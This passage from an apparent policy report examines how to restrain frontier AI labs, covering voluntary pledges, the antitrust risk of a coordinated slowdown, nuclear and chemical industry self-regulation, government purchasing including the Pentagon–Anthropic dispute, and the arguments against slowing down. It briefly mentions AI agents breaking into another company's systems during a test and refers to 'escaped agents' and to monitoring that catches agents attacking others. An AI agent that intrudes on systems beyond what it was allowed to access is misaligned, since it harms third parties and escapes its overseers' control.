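On 9 November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, an initiative of the French president, Emmanuel Macron. Neither the American nor the Chinese government joined. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that signers promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have outside testing "where appropriate". The call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. Companies can also choose the pledge that suits them. OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the Paris Call and the White House accord, while Microsoft signed only the Paris Call, and Google and Meta signed only the White House accord.

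Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum publishes advice on testing and funds safety research, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. This gives the labs a place to warn one another, which the airlines lacked before the TWA crash described earlier. But the Forum does not inspect or fine its members.

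### Why slowing down together may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an American competition law, prohibits agreements between companies that restrain trade. Courts treat agreements among rivals to raise prices or limit output as illegal whether or not they do any good, but weigh the benefits and harms of most other agreements. If labs agreed to train more slowly or release models later, their customers would get less for the same money, much as if the labs had agreed to limit output. Prosecutors can criminally charge executives who take part in a cartel.

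Courts have been wary of safety as an excuse for agreements that limit competition. American engineers once defended a professional rule against competing on price by arguing that cheap work would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this in 1978, holding that companies cannot justify such an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful. The risk is that rivals allowed to hold back a dangerous technology together could also hold back a useful one. In 1969, the US government accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced smog, and they settled without admitting guilt.

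Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. They accuse the companies of illegally agreeing to improve their products more slowly, and want triple damages. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the plaintiffs rely on public statements rather than leaked documents or secret witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other leaders' replies as acceptance. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake.

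The suit may well fail. Similar behaviour by rivals is legal if each decides for itself, so the plaintiffs must prove an agreement, and "Dario is right" is weak evidence of one. They must also show that they lost something. The labs could argue that nobody slowed down, which might be a good defence but would be their most awkward one.

A real agreement to slow down could expose the labs to large antitrust damages. Suppose 10 million subscribers proved that a slowdown made their service worth $2 a month less for a year. Their loss would be $240 million, which courts would triple to $720 million. American law lets plaintiffs collect the whole sum from any one member of a conspiracy, so each lab would risk paying the full $720 million.

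Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver so that competitors could discuss safety without legal risk. Two days later Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for one, and the next day the company confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs cite Amodei's request as evidence that the labs knew the risk, and Altman's reply as evidence that they went ahead anyway.

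Amodei and Altman could both be right, because they may have had different activities in mind. Labs can share test methods and warn each other about escaped agents with little legal risk. An agreed limit on computing or a common release date would be much harder to defend. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law allows more joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

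AI companies also asked Congress and regulators for a broader antitrust exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration called this "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to protect leading companies from newcomers, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse. An American exemption would not protect the labs in Europe, where, as Constantin noted, the European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004.

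When the US Chamber of Commerce put a question to antitrust experts in November, most of those who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). A company can already ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a planned agreement. Guidance is quicker than a new law and leaves less room for abuse. But a favourable answer doesn't stop customers from suing, as the four subscribers did.

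Congress has provided stronger protection for emergencies. Under the Defense Production Act, companies that join a government-supervised voluntary agreement have a defence against antitrust suits. In 2020 officials used this provision to let rival suppliers coordinate deliveries of medical equipment. A law that directly limited the pace of AI development would also solve the antitrust problem, because labs that obeyed it would not be making an agreement with each other.

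A lab can also slow down on its own, without needing permission, and see whether its rivals follow, as in the previous section's model of pacing. Executives would have to be careful about publicly inviting each other to slow down.

### How nuclear operators police each other

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. They had realised that one careless operator could turn the public against every reactor in the country. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 study of the institute *Hostages of Each Other*.

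Every company that runs an American nuclear power plant belongs to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). About every two years, a team that includes staff from other utilities spends roughly two weeks at each plant watching people work, then grades it from 1 (best) to 5. INPO does not publish the grades, but the chief executives see one another's at a yearly meeting. A bad grade is embarrassing there and can raise the premium that the operators' joint insurer charges.

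Even so, peer pressure was not always enough without action by the regulator. INPO spent years urging Philadelphia Electric to improve its Peach Bottom plant, with little success. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO's president then told the company's directors that its management was to blame, and its two top executives soon left.

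The average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and about one a year by the early 1990s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but nobody can separate its share, because the commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and operators replaced equipment and improved training.

Most nuclear utilities sold electricity in their own region without competition, so an engineer from another utility could see everything without threatening the business. Labs lack this advantage because their customers can switch to a rival. An accident at one lab may therefore bring business to its rivals as well as damage the rivals' reputations.

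### What happened without penalties

The chemical industry tried a gentler approach. In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian companies started a programme called Responsible Care the next year, and the main American trade association adopted it in the late 1980s. Members had to accept codes of practice on matters such as pollution and accident prevention. For more than a decade, though, members judged their own progress, with no required outside checks and no set penalties for falling short.

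King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether companies in the programme improved faster than similar companies outside it. They used the reports on toxic releases that American factories have had to file since 1987, covering several thousand plants and well over a thousand companies up to 1996. They weighted each release by the chemical's toxicity, then compared each plant's total with the total expected for a plant of its size in the same industry and year.

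Members did not improve faster than non-members, and by some of the estimates they improved more slowly. Companies with relatively high emissions were also more likely to belong, perhaps because they had the most to gain from a better reputation. Emissions fell across the industry during these years, so a member could truthfully advertise its progress even though non-members were improving at least as fast.

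Companies chose whether to join, and members may have differed from non-members in ways the data did not capture. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), a later study of 3,278 plants, tried to correct for this and estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average.

The same two economists found a different result for accidents. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) estimated that Responsible Care cut the number of accidents at members' plants by about 69%. One plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and stops its production, while most of the harm from routine pollution falls on the neighbours. The programme may have helped companies prevent accidents they already had an interest in avoiding.

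If that is right, the White House accord could work quite well for some risks. A lab whose agents break into other companies' systems faces lawsuits, investigations and angry customers, so it already has reasons to improve its monitoring, and shared standards would help it do so. The accord would do less about a profitable model that mainly endangers people outside the lab.

| | INPO | Responsible Care in its first decade | White House accord |
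| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who checks? | A joint institute, with staff from other plants | The company itself | An auditor hired by the company |
| Who sees the result? | All the chief executives; the regulator also has access | The company and its trade association | The company's board |
| What happens to a company that falls short? | Pressure from peers, higher premiums, and possibly a shutdown by the regulator | No set penalty | No set penalty |

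The outside auditor is an improvement on early Responsible Care, which added compulsory outside certification only in the 2000s. To get closer to INPO, the six companies could have their auditors grade them on a common scale and show the grades to all six chief executives. Independent evaluators would have to inspect the labs, since no lab will show a rival how its next model works. Comparing safety grades should carry much less antitrust risk than agreeing on a release date.

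The regulator is harder to replace. Peach Bottom closed because a public agency had the power to close it. If an auditor reports in 2027 that a lab's monitoring does not work, under the accord the lab's own directors are responsible for getting it fixed, and the lab may keep selling the model in the meantime.

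## Can buyers make safety a condition of sale?

Customers can refuse to buy a model even when no rule stops the lab from selling it. Most of the forces described so far penalize haste. Purchasing can also make caution profitable, because a lab that meets a customer's safety requirement wins the sale from a rival that does not. This pressure works through labs' commercial incentives, so it can grow as they compete harder for customers.

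A buyer can make safety a condition of sale only if it is large enough to matter to the lab, able to check what the lab tells it, willing to buy elsewhere, and concerned about the risk in question. A bank that fears losing its clients' data will pay for protection against leaks, but that protection does nothing to stop a stranger from using the same model to design a pathogen.

### How much business it takes

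Suppose a group of customers spends V a year with a lab and asks it to delay each new model until outsiders have tested it. If the lab ignores them, they notice with probability p and then leave with probability w, so the lab can expect to lose p × w × V in the following year. A month's delay would cost Anthropic nearly $700 million on the earlier estimate, so it would lose less by delaying for a month than by ignoring the request if p × w × V is larger than that.

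If both probabilities are 50%, the customers need to spend about $2.8 billion a year, or 4% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. If both are 10%, they need to spend $70 billion, slightly more than all of that revenue. A fairly small group of customers that checked a lab's claims and was prepared to leave could therefore influence it more than a much larger group that did neither.

### What governments ask for

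Governments are the most promising buyers, because they are large and responsible for the public's safety. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the general rules in memoranda to federal agencies. One from April 2025, M-25-21, covers AI whose output is the main basis for decisions that affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before using them, assess their effects and monitor them. A companion memo on purchasing, M-25-22, deals with data ownership, dependence on a single supplier and a preference for American products. Both replaced memos from the previous administration, as the Department of Energy (2026) noted in a letter about its own contracts, and the next administration could replace them just as easily.

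In a further memo that December, the budget office's director told agencies to buy only language models that meet two standards, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality (Vought 2025, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*). Agencies must also ask suppliers for documents such as model cards, in which labs often report their tests for dangerous abilities, but a worrying result does not rule out a purchase.

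The General Services Administration (GSA) buys goods and services for much of the federal government. Its first draft of an AI contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered all AI and would have let the government use a supplier's system "for any lawful Government purpose". By June, GSA had dropped that licence and narrowed the clause to protecting data in language models, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The final version took effect on 19 October with some of the changes that industry groups had asked for (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). The clause is a temporary departure from the standard rules, and GSA can use it while preparing a permanent one (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

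The terms on model changes may be the most useful part for safety. Suppliers must give notice before they replace a model, and the agency can access the successor and run its own tests. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends that private companies copy this structure. An agency could use the time to look for dangerous behaviour, though most will probably test whether the new model can still do their administrative work.

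Cloud services, including most AI models, usually also need authorisation under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). At the strictest level, outside assessors check hundreds of security controls, and the supplier has to keep reporting afterwards. These requirements protect government data and may also make models hosted on the authorised systems harder to steal.

European buyers can use model contract clauses, updated in March 2025 by a network of public purchasers that the European Commission supports. The fuller version follows the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as sorting job applicants, and covers risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. The clauses are voluntary and leave liability to the rest of the contract. British guidance advises officials to assess risks before they buy, protect personal data and avoid becoming dependent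 on one supplier. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models for catastrophic dangers, but the guidance does not make contracts conditional on the results.

| Rule | Main concern | Bearing on catastrophic risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OMB M-25-21 | Rights and safety in an agency's own uses | Only if the agency's own use could cause a catastrophe |
| OMB M-25-22 | Data, competition, American supply | None |
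| OMB M-26-04 | Truthfulness and political bias | Indirect: agencies see model documents |
| GSA clause | Government data; notice of new models | Indirect: agencies may run their own tests |
| FedRAMP | Cloud security | Indirect: may make models harder to steal |
| European model clauses | High-risk uses, data, oversight | Little on models' general dangers |
| British guidance | Data, fairness, value for money | None required |

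None of these rules covers whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, or whether the lab can control the agents it is testing. Officials wrote them to protect agencies and the people agencies serve, which is the usual purpose of a purchasing rule.

### When the Pentagon wanted fewer limits

The largest dispute so far between a lab and a customer was over limits the customer wanted removed. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, had used a special version of Anthropic's Claude since March 2025. The terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine selects and attacks targets by itself. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year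 agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn it asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered that every Pentagon AI contract include similar wording. He met Dario Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and said that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. He said he would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk if it did not agree within three days, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits, which would have meant treating it as essential to national security.

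Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that companies doing business with the military could have no commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal designation reached Anthropic on 4 March. The same morning, the official negotiating for the Pentagon emailed Amodei, "we are very close here".

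Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to choose human targets, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do with Americans' data. It offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. It also showed that it could not alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested every new version first.

The Pentagon's case is stronger than Hegseth's rhetoric suggests. A commander needs to know that a system will work during a battle, and Anthropic trains values and refusals into its models before delivering them. Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank close to the administration, that the Pentagon could not accept such uncertainty from a supplier its missions depend on. Elected governments, rather than suppliers, are also supposed to decide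 which lawful operations an army carries out.

### Two courts, two laws

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. On 27 August, Judge Lin ruled for the company on almost every claim. The first law defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she found nothing to suggest that Anthropic would do so. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. She concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for publicly criticising them, and that Hegseth had no authority to order contractors to boycott the company. She stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

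The federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the government on 25 September under the second law, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a system (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, D.C. Circuit, 2026). The majority held that Anthropic's built-in restrictions were enough to show this risk, since they had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. It also pointed to a dispute over whether the terms allowed the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. On the First Amendment, it found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions.

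Judge Lin had interpreted some of the same events differently. The refusals she examined came from a commercial version of Claude at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. Amodei had also told the Pentagon that he did not object to the military operation.

According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority looked at "what Anthropic does, not why". Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant the law for hostile actors who use deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, a supplier becomes a risk just by being willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. CCIA represents technology companies and dislikes the ruling, but the consequence Henderson describes matters to any lab that builds limits into a model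 and will not remove them on request.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even those with no bad motive, and that Hegseth skipped the advance notice the law requires (petition quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to agree, because it has reversed similar pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018.

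### What the dispute cost

The Pentagon's two-year agreement was worth about 26 hours of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, so the company could easily afford to lose it. Hegseth's wider ban was much more dangerous because it would have forced other customers to choose between Anthropic and the military. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the designation. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the court that the full measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

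Judge Lin suspended the measures on 26 March, before most of that damage could happen. The government had by then told her that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a law firm's summary. But in April the appeals court declined to suspend the exclusion under the second law and called the harm a "relatively contained risk" to one company, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

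By the four conditions, the Pentagon was a powerful buyer. It was large, could test models, and was prepared to leave, although other parts of the government were soon trying to obtain Anthropic's new Mythos model. But the risk it cared about was that a model might refuse an order. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. By keeping its two limits, Anthropic showed that a lab can refuse even a very large customer, but it also showed every other lab what it might lose by refusing.

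### What business customers ask for

Companies check AI suppliers before they buy. A large customer typically sends a security questionnaire about encryption, staff access, how long the supplier keeps data, and whether it trains models on what customers type. Many customers also want an outside auditor's report on these controls. The questions overlap heavily with those for any other online service.

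The main AI-specific certificate is for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. The standard covers an organisation's management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits. An outside body checks these, normally issues a three-year certificate, and checks again each year. In January 2025, Anthropic announced that it had been certified. But the standard sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be, and a company chooses which parts of its business to include and hires its own certifier. A year later, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and nothing in the standard prevented this.

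Contracts put some financial pressure on labs, which commonly promise to defend business customers against copyright claims over a model's output and to report breaches of the customer's data. But labs also tend to cap their liability, often at what the customer paid over the previous year. These terms cover losses to the customer. If a lab's agents broke into another company during a test, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, a standard promise to report data breaches would not oblige the lab to tell customers whose data was untouched.

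There is little evidence that safety affects which model a company chooses. In mid-2025 the investment firm Menlo Ventures surveyed 150 technical leaders about their use of language models. Only 11% had changed supplier in the previous year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier, and Menlo concluded that performance drove their choices. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, and the market has changed greatly since the survey. Anthropic had both the best grade in the *AI Safety Index* and the fastest growth described earlier, but this is equally consistent with customers rewarding safety and with customers preferring Claude for writing software.

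A certificate can help a company win business without making it much safer. In *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010), David Levine and Michael Toffel compared nearly 1,000 companies in California. Those that adopted ISO 9001, a standard for quality management, were more likely to survive, and their sales grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not. Well-run companies may be more likely to seek certification, so the standard may not have caused the sales growth. The injury figures are still a reason not to assume that a certificate for good management will reduce a harm that customers did not ask about.

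### When suppliers graded themselves

The Pentagon has more experience than any other buyer of making a security standard a condition of sale. Since the end of 2017, contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified defence information have had to meet 110 security requirements. At first, contractors attested to their own compliance, but in 2019 the department's inspector general found that they were not consistently applying the requirements.

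From late 2020 many contractors had to submit a score, on a scale from −203 to 110, but they could still calculate it themselves. MORSECORP, a company in Massachusetts, reported 104 in January 2021. An outside consultant told it in July 2022 that the true figure was −142. The company did not correct its score until June 2023, three months after receiving a subpoena, and in 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle a False Claims Act case.

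The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification replaces much of this self-grading. It began to appear in contracts in November 2025, with outside certification scheduled to become a regular requirement for more sensitive work a year later. Assessors return every three years, and a senior company official must confirm compliance annually. Assessors may not grade companies they have advised. Contractors still choose and pay their assessors, which creates the same conflict of interest that corrupted pollution audits in Gujarat, but government staff carry out the assessments at the highest level.

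It is too early to say whether certification has reduced data theft, but its slow introduction is discouraging. The Pentagon was a dominant customer with its own strong interest in keeping secrets, yet it took about eight years to go from imposing the duty to having outsiders check compliance. If a purchasing rule for AI began with self-attestation, many generations of models might pass before outsiders checked compliance.

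### Paying for other people's safety

Customers have good reasons to pay for a model that does not delete their files, but much less reason to pay for protection against disasters that would mostly hurt other people. The example in the section on liability was a safety measure that costs $1.5 billion a year and prevents $2.5 billion in expected harm. Suppose a lab has 1,000 equal business customers, which together make up a tenth of the world economy and would bear a tenth of that harm. Each would have to pay $1.5 million for a benefit to itself of $250,000, so they would decline even if they all negotiated together.

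A shared standard could avoid this problem by combining public safety with reliability. Suppose a reliability programme costs each customer another $500,000 a year and saves it $2 million in failures. Safety and reliability together then cost $2 million and are worth $2.25 million to the customer, so it would rather buy both than neither. But a rival could offer reliability alone, which would leave the customer $1.5 million better off instead of $250,000. The combined standard would last only if no cheaper certificate were available, or if large buyers insisted on the full one.

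For some risks the two kinds of safety overlap, and the extra cost is small. Monitoring that stops an agent from wiping a customer's database can also catch it attacking somebody else's. Customers may therefore pay for better control of agents out of self-interest, and an insurer that required it would give them another reason to. Protection against biological misuse is harder to sell this way. The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention got in the way of legitimate work, and a customer in that position will ask for fewer safeguards.

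The US government once gave car buyers such a combined standard. In 1964 Congress told the General Services Administration to set safety requirements for the cars that federal agencies bought. The agency listed 17 features for the 1967 models. Most of them, such as padded dashboards and impact-absorbing steering columns, protected the people in the car, but the list also included equipment to reduce exhaust fumes, which mainly benefits everyone else. A 1966 law led to compulsory standards for all new cars, and the first of these drew on the agency's list. Because the law followed so quickly, nobody can tell how far federal purchasing alone would have changed ordinary cars.

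An AI lab can more easily make a separate product for a demanding customer. Anthropic already sold the Pentagon its own version of Claude, with fewer restrictions than the public one. It could also sell a cautious buyer a version with more restrictions, without changing the product for anyone else. A condition on the developer itself, such as outside testing of the models its staff use internally, would be harder to satisfy this way, but none of the purchasing rules in the table includes such a condition.

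## What are the arguments against holding the labs back?

Jensen Huang of Nvidia thinks customers already restrain the labs enough. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown* (Huamani, 2026) quotes him as saying, "The market forces are already there." Mark Zuckerberg made a similar point about liability. Both overstate the pressure, because customers mostly pay for their own protection and liability is weakest when the damage exceeds what a company can pay. Other objections are harder to answer. Some critics accept that the labs may be moving too fast but argue that restraint would fail or do more harm than good.

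### A lead of about four months

If careful companies slow down, less careful or foreign ones may overtake them. President Trump used this argument when he rejected a slowdown in September 2026, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". It has persuaded the public less. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compared five national polls from that year, and in each, between 55% and 77% of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down.

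The closest foreign rivals are Chinese labs that publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* describes Chinese labs as the global default for such models. The writer Cory Doctorow's *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses* (2026) cites an estimate that Chinese labs trail the American frontier by four months.

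How long this lead would last depends on how much the American labs slow down. If they stopped and the Chinese labs kept up their pace, the gap would close in four months. If they continued at half speed, it would close in eight. The American labs also have stronger models that they have not released, so their real lead is longer. The last column of the table assumes, for illustration, that these models add three months to the lead.

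| Pace of American labs | Months until a 4-month lead is gone | Months until a 7-month lead is gone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stopped | 4 | 7 |
| Half speed | 8 | 14 |
| Three-quarters speed | 16 | 28 |

Three extra weeks of testing would use up about a sixth of a four-month lead. If every later model also came out three weeks later than originally planned, the delay would not shrink the lead any further.

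The table probably understates how long the lead would last, because followers learn from leaders and would have less to learn if the leaders' models stopped improving. In distillation, for example, a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one. danielms (2026) also argues in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* that the labs' internal models are far ahead of open-weight ones at AI research, and that the gap is probably widening. On this view, developers working with open models lack the computing power to start a cycle of AI improving itself, so Congress could pause frontier development without banning open models. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill for such a pause. But danielms works for a company that serves open-weight models, so has a commercial reason to oppose restrictions on them.

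The displacement argument is strong against an American pause of a year or more that China doesn't join, but much weaker against testing and monitoring that delay the labs by a few weeks. It also assumes that the leader will use its lead well. Having a lead does little to make AI safer if American labs are never allowed to give up any of it for safety. A lab that pauses alone would lose ground first to other American labs, which are its closest competitors, but a federal law would bind them too.

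### Rules that only big labs can afford

Doctorow suspects that the labs want a slowdown for commercial reasons. Customers can easily switch chatbots, so a lab may lose them to a better model before it has earned back what it spent on its own. An agreement not to compete could end this race, but antitrust law prohibits one, and cheap Chinese models would take the labs' customers anyway. Doctorow argues that if the government accepted that superintelligence threatened human survival, it could permit the agreement and ban the Chinese models.

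Several others read the September statements on pacing similarly. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the plan a cartel by another name, according to 财联社's *科技业锐评四巨头放缓AI发展言论* (2026). *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) pointed out that the big American labs were warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models eroded their commercial edge. The investor Ben Horowitz defended open models as critical for security, innovation and competition in *Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), a discussion from July. His firm's *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024) had already called bad government policy the greatest threat to start-ups. Gomez and Horowitz have interests of their own, since Gomez competes with the leading labs and Horowitz invests in start-ups.

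The economic worry is sound. If complying with a safety law cost every developer $20 million a year, that would be 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but 20% of the revenue of a start-up that earns $100 million.

Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, shows that regulation can favor the largest firms. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) tracked the outside technology suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used. In the week after enforcement began in May 2018, websites used 15% fewer suppliers for European visitors. The websites were more likely to keep the largest suppliers, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. Most of the change had disappeared by the end of the year, but it lasted in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely.

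Legislators can avoid much of this by exempting small companies. Most of California's duties start at $500 million of revenue, and the FRONTIER Act's strictest ones at $5 billion. A limit based only on computing is riskier for small companies. David Sacks warned that the limit of 10²⁵ operations in Anthropic's draft bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A start-up that trains with a tenth of that amount and triples it every year would reach the limit in about two years. Exemptions also have a drawback, because a small company with a dangerous model is the least able to pay for the harm it causes.

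The evidence for Doctorow's account of the labs' motives is mixed. Anthropic's price cuts fit it, but few business customers in the Menlo Ventures survey had changed supplier. Doctorow also doubted that the labs could be profitable under ordinary accounting, though Anthropic reported an operating profit for the second quarter of 2026.

The leading labs do not all want to restrict open models. In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 20 other companies warned against "premature restrictions" on them (Su, 2026, *Nvidia and 20-plus companies warn against ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*). OpenAI and Google signed the warning within days, but Anthropic did not. Anthropic said it opposed a ban, but Masnick argued on the technology site Techdirt that the company wanted to prohibit everything that made open models good.

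Stoller (2026) argues in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* that a more immediate danger is that the people building AI will decide how they are governed. That is a good reason for legislators to write the rules without relying on the labs' drafts, but not for having no rules.

### Lives and income lost to delay

If AI speeds up medical progress, people will die during a pause who would otherwise have lived. Suppose a year's delay in AI causes a million such deaths. Whether the delay is still worthwhile depends on how many people an AI disaster would kill and how much the delay lowers its probability.

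| Deaths in the disaster | How far a one-year delay must lower its probability to save more lives than it costs |
| --- | --- |
| 1 million | 100 percentage points |
| 100 million | 1 percentage point |
| 1 billion | 0.1 percentage points |
| 8 billion | about 0.01 percentage points |

Someone who expects AI disasters to kill a million people at worst should therefore oppose the delay, since its benefits could match its harms only if it prevented a disaster that was otherwise certain. Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone should accept the delay even for a tiny reduction in that risk. People who agree on the size of the danger can still disagree about the delay, because they may expect it to reduce the danger by different amounts. If nobody uses the extra year to make models safer, the delay may only postpone the disaster.

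The economist Charles Jones made a similar comparison for income in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In one of his examples, AI raises growth to 10% a year but brings a 1% yearly risk of human extinction. If people value each doubling of income equally, they should run this risk for about 40 years. They would have about a two in three chance of surviving that long, and if they did, they would be about 55 times richer. If the value of extra income falls faster than this as people get richer, they should accept far less risk. They should accept more if AI also helps them live longer.

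A delay in AI need not delay medicine by the same amount. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, discuss the objection that clinical trials, rather than drug discovery, hold up new treatments. If trials are the main cause of delay, a year without new frontier models might lead to 100,000 deaths instead of a million, and the reductions in the table would shrink to a tenth of their size. Researchers could also keep using existing models.

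Kapoor and colleagues want to make trials faster, though, and if they succeeded, a pause in AI would do more harm. They also say that people are already losing benefits because of resistance to self-driving cars, which are safer than human drivers. Keeping a finished, safer product off the road clearly does harm, but the harm from training the next model a few months later is much less certain, because nobody knows what discoveries it would have led to.

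A month's delay for testing is fairly easy to defend. If delaying AI leads to a million deaths a year, a month's delay leads to about 83,000. Lowering the probability of a disaster that would kill a billion people by a hundredth of a percentage point would prevent more deaths than that in expectation. A pause of several years needs much better evidence that it would make AI safer.

### Resilience before restraint

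Kapoor and two colleagues think many of the industry's critics make the same mistake as its chief executives by expecting superintelligence to transform society by itself. These critics therefore treat slower progress as the main protection. The three researchers expect AI to improve quickly but think people and organisations will determine how fast it changes the world. Narayanan and Kapoor set out an earlier version of this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet.

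Some opponents of holding the labs back would reform institutions and make resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, central to managing AI risks. This could include repairing software flaws faster, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and keeping hospitals running during a cyberattack. These measures would help whichever country's model an attacker used. That matters because the spread of open-weight models shows the limits of safeguards that depend on the developer, as Hall argues in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*. A lab can refuse dangerous requests to its own service but cannot recall a model that people have downloaded.

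Kapoor and colleagues also tested whether AI agents could do open-ended research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. This is consistent with METR's finding that Anthropic had sped up, because AI can speed up a company's researchers without being able to replace them.

Their proposals have more in common with restraint than their criticism suggests. They write that slowing the pace of change "can buy valuable time to shape technology’s impacts", but object when preserving the status quo becomes a goal in itself. They take seriously the possibility that AI could improve itself, and want early warning of it. They also keep alignment as one defence among several. Time and resilience depend on each other. If an American lab finds that its new model can break into a common type of software, the four-month lead gives defenders about four months to repair the software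 before attackers can download a similar model.

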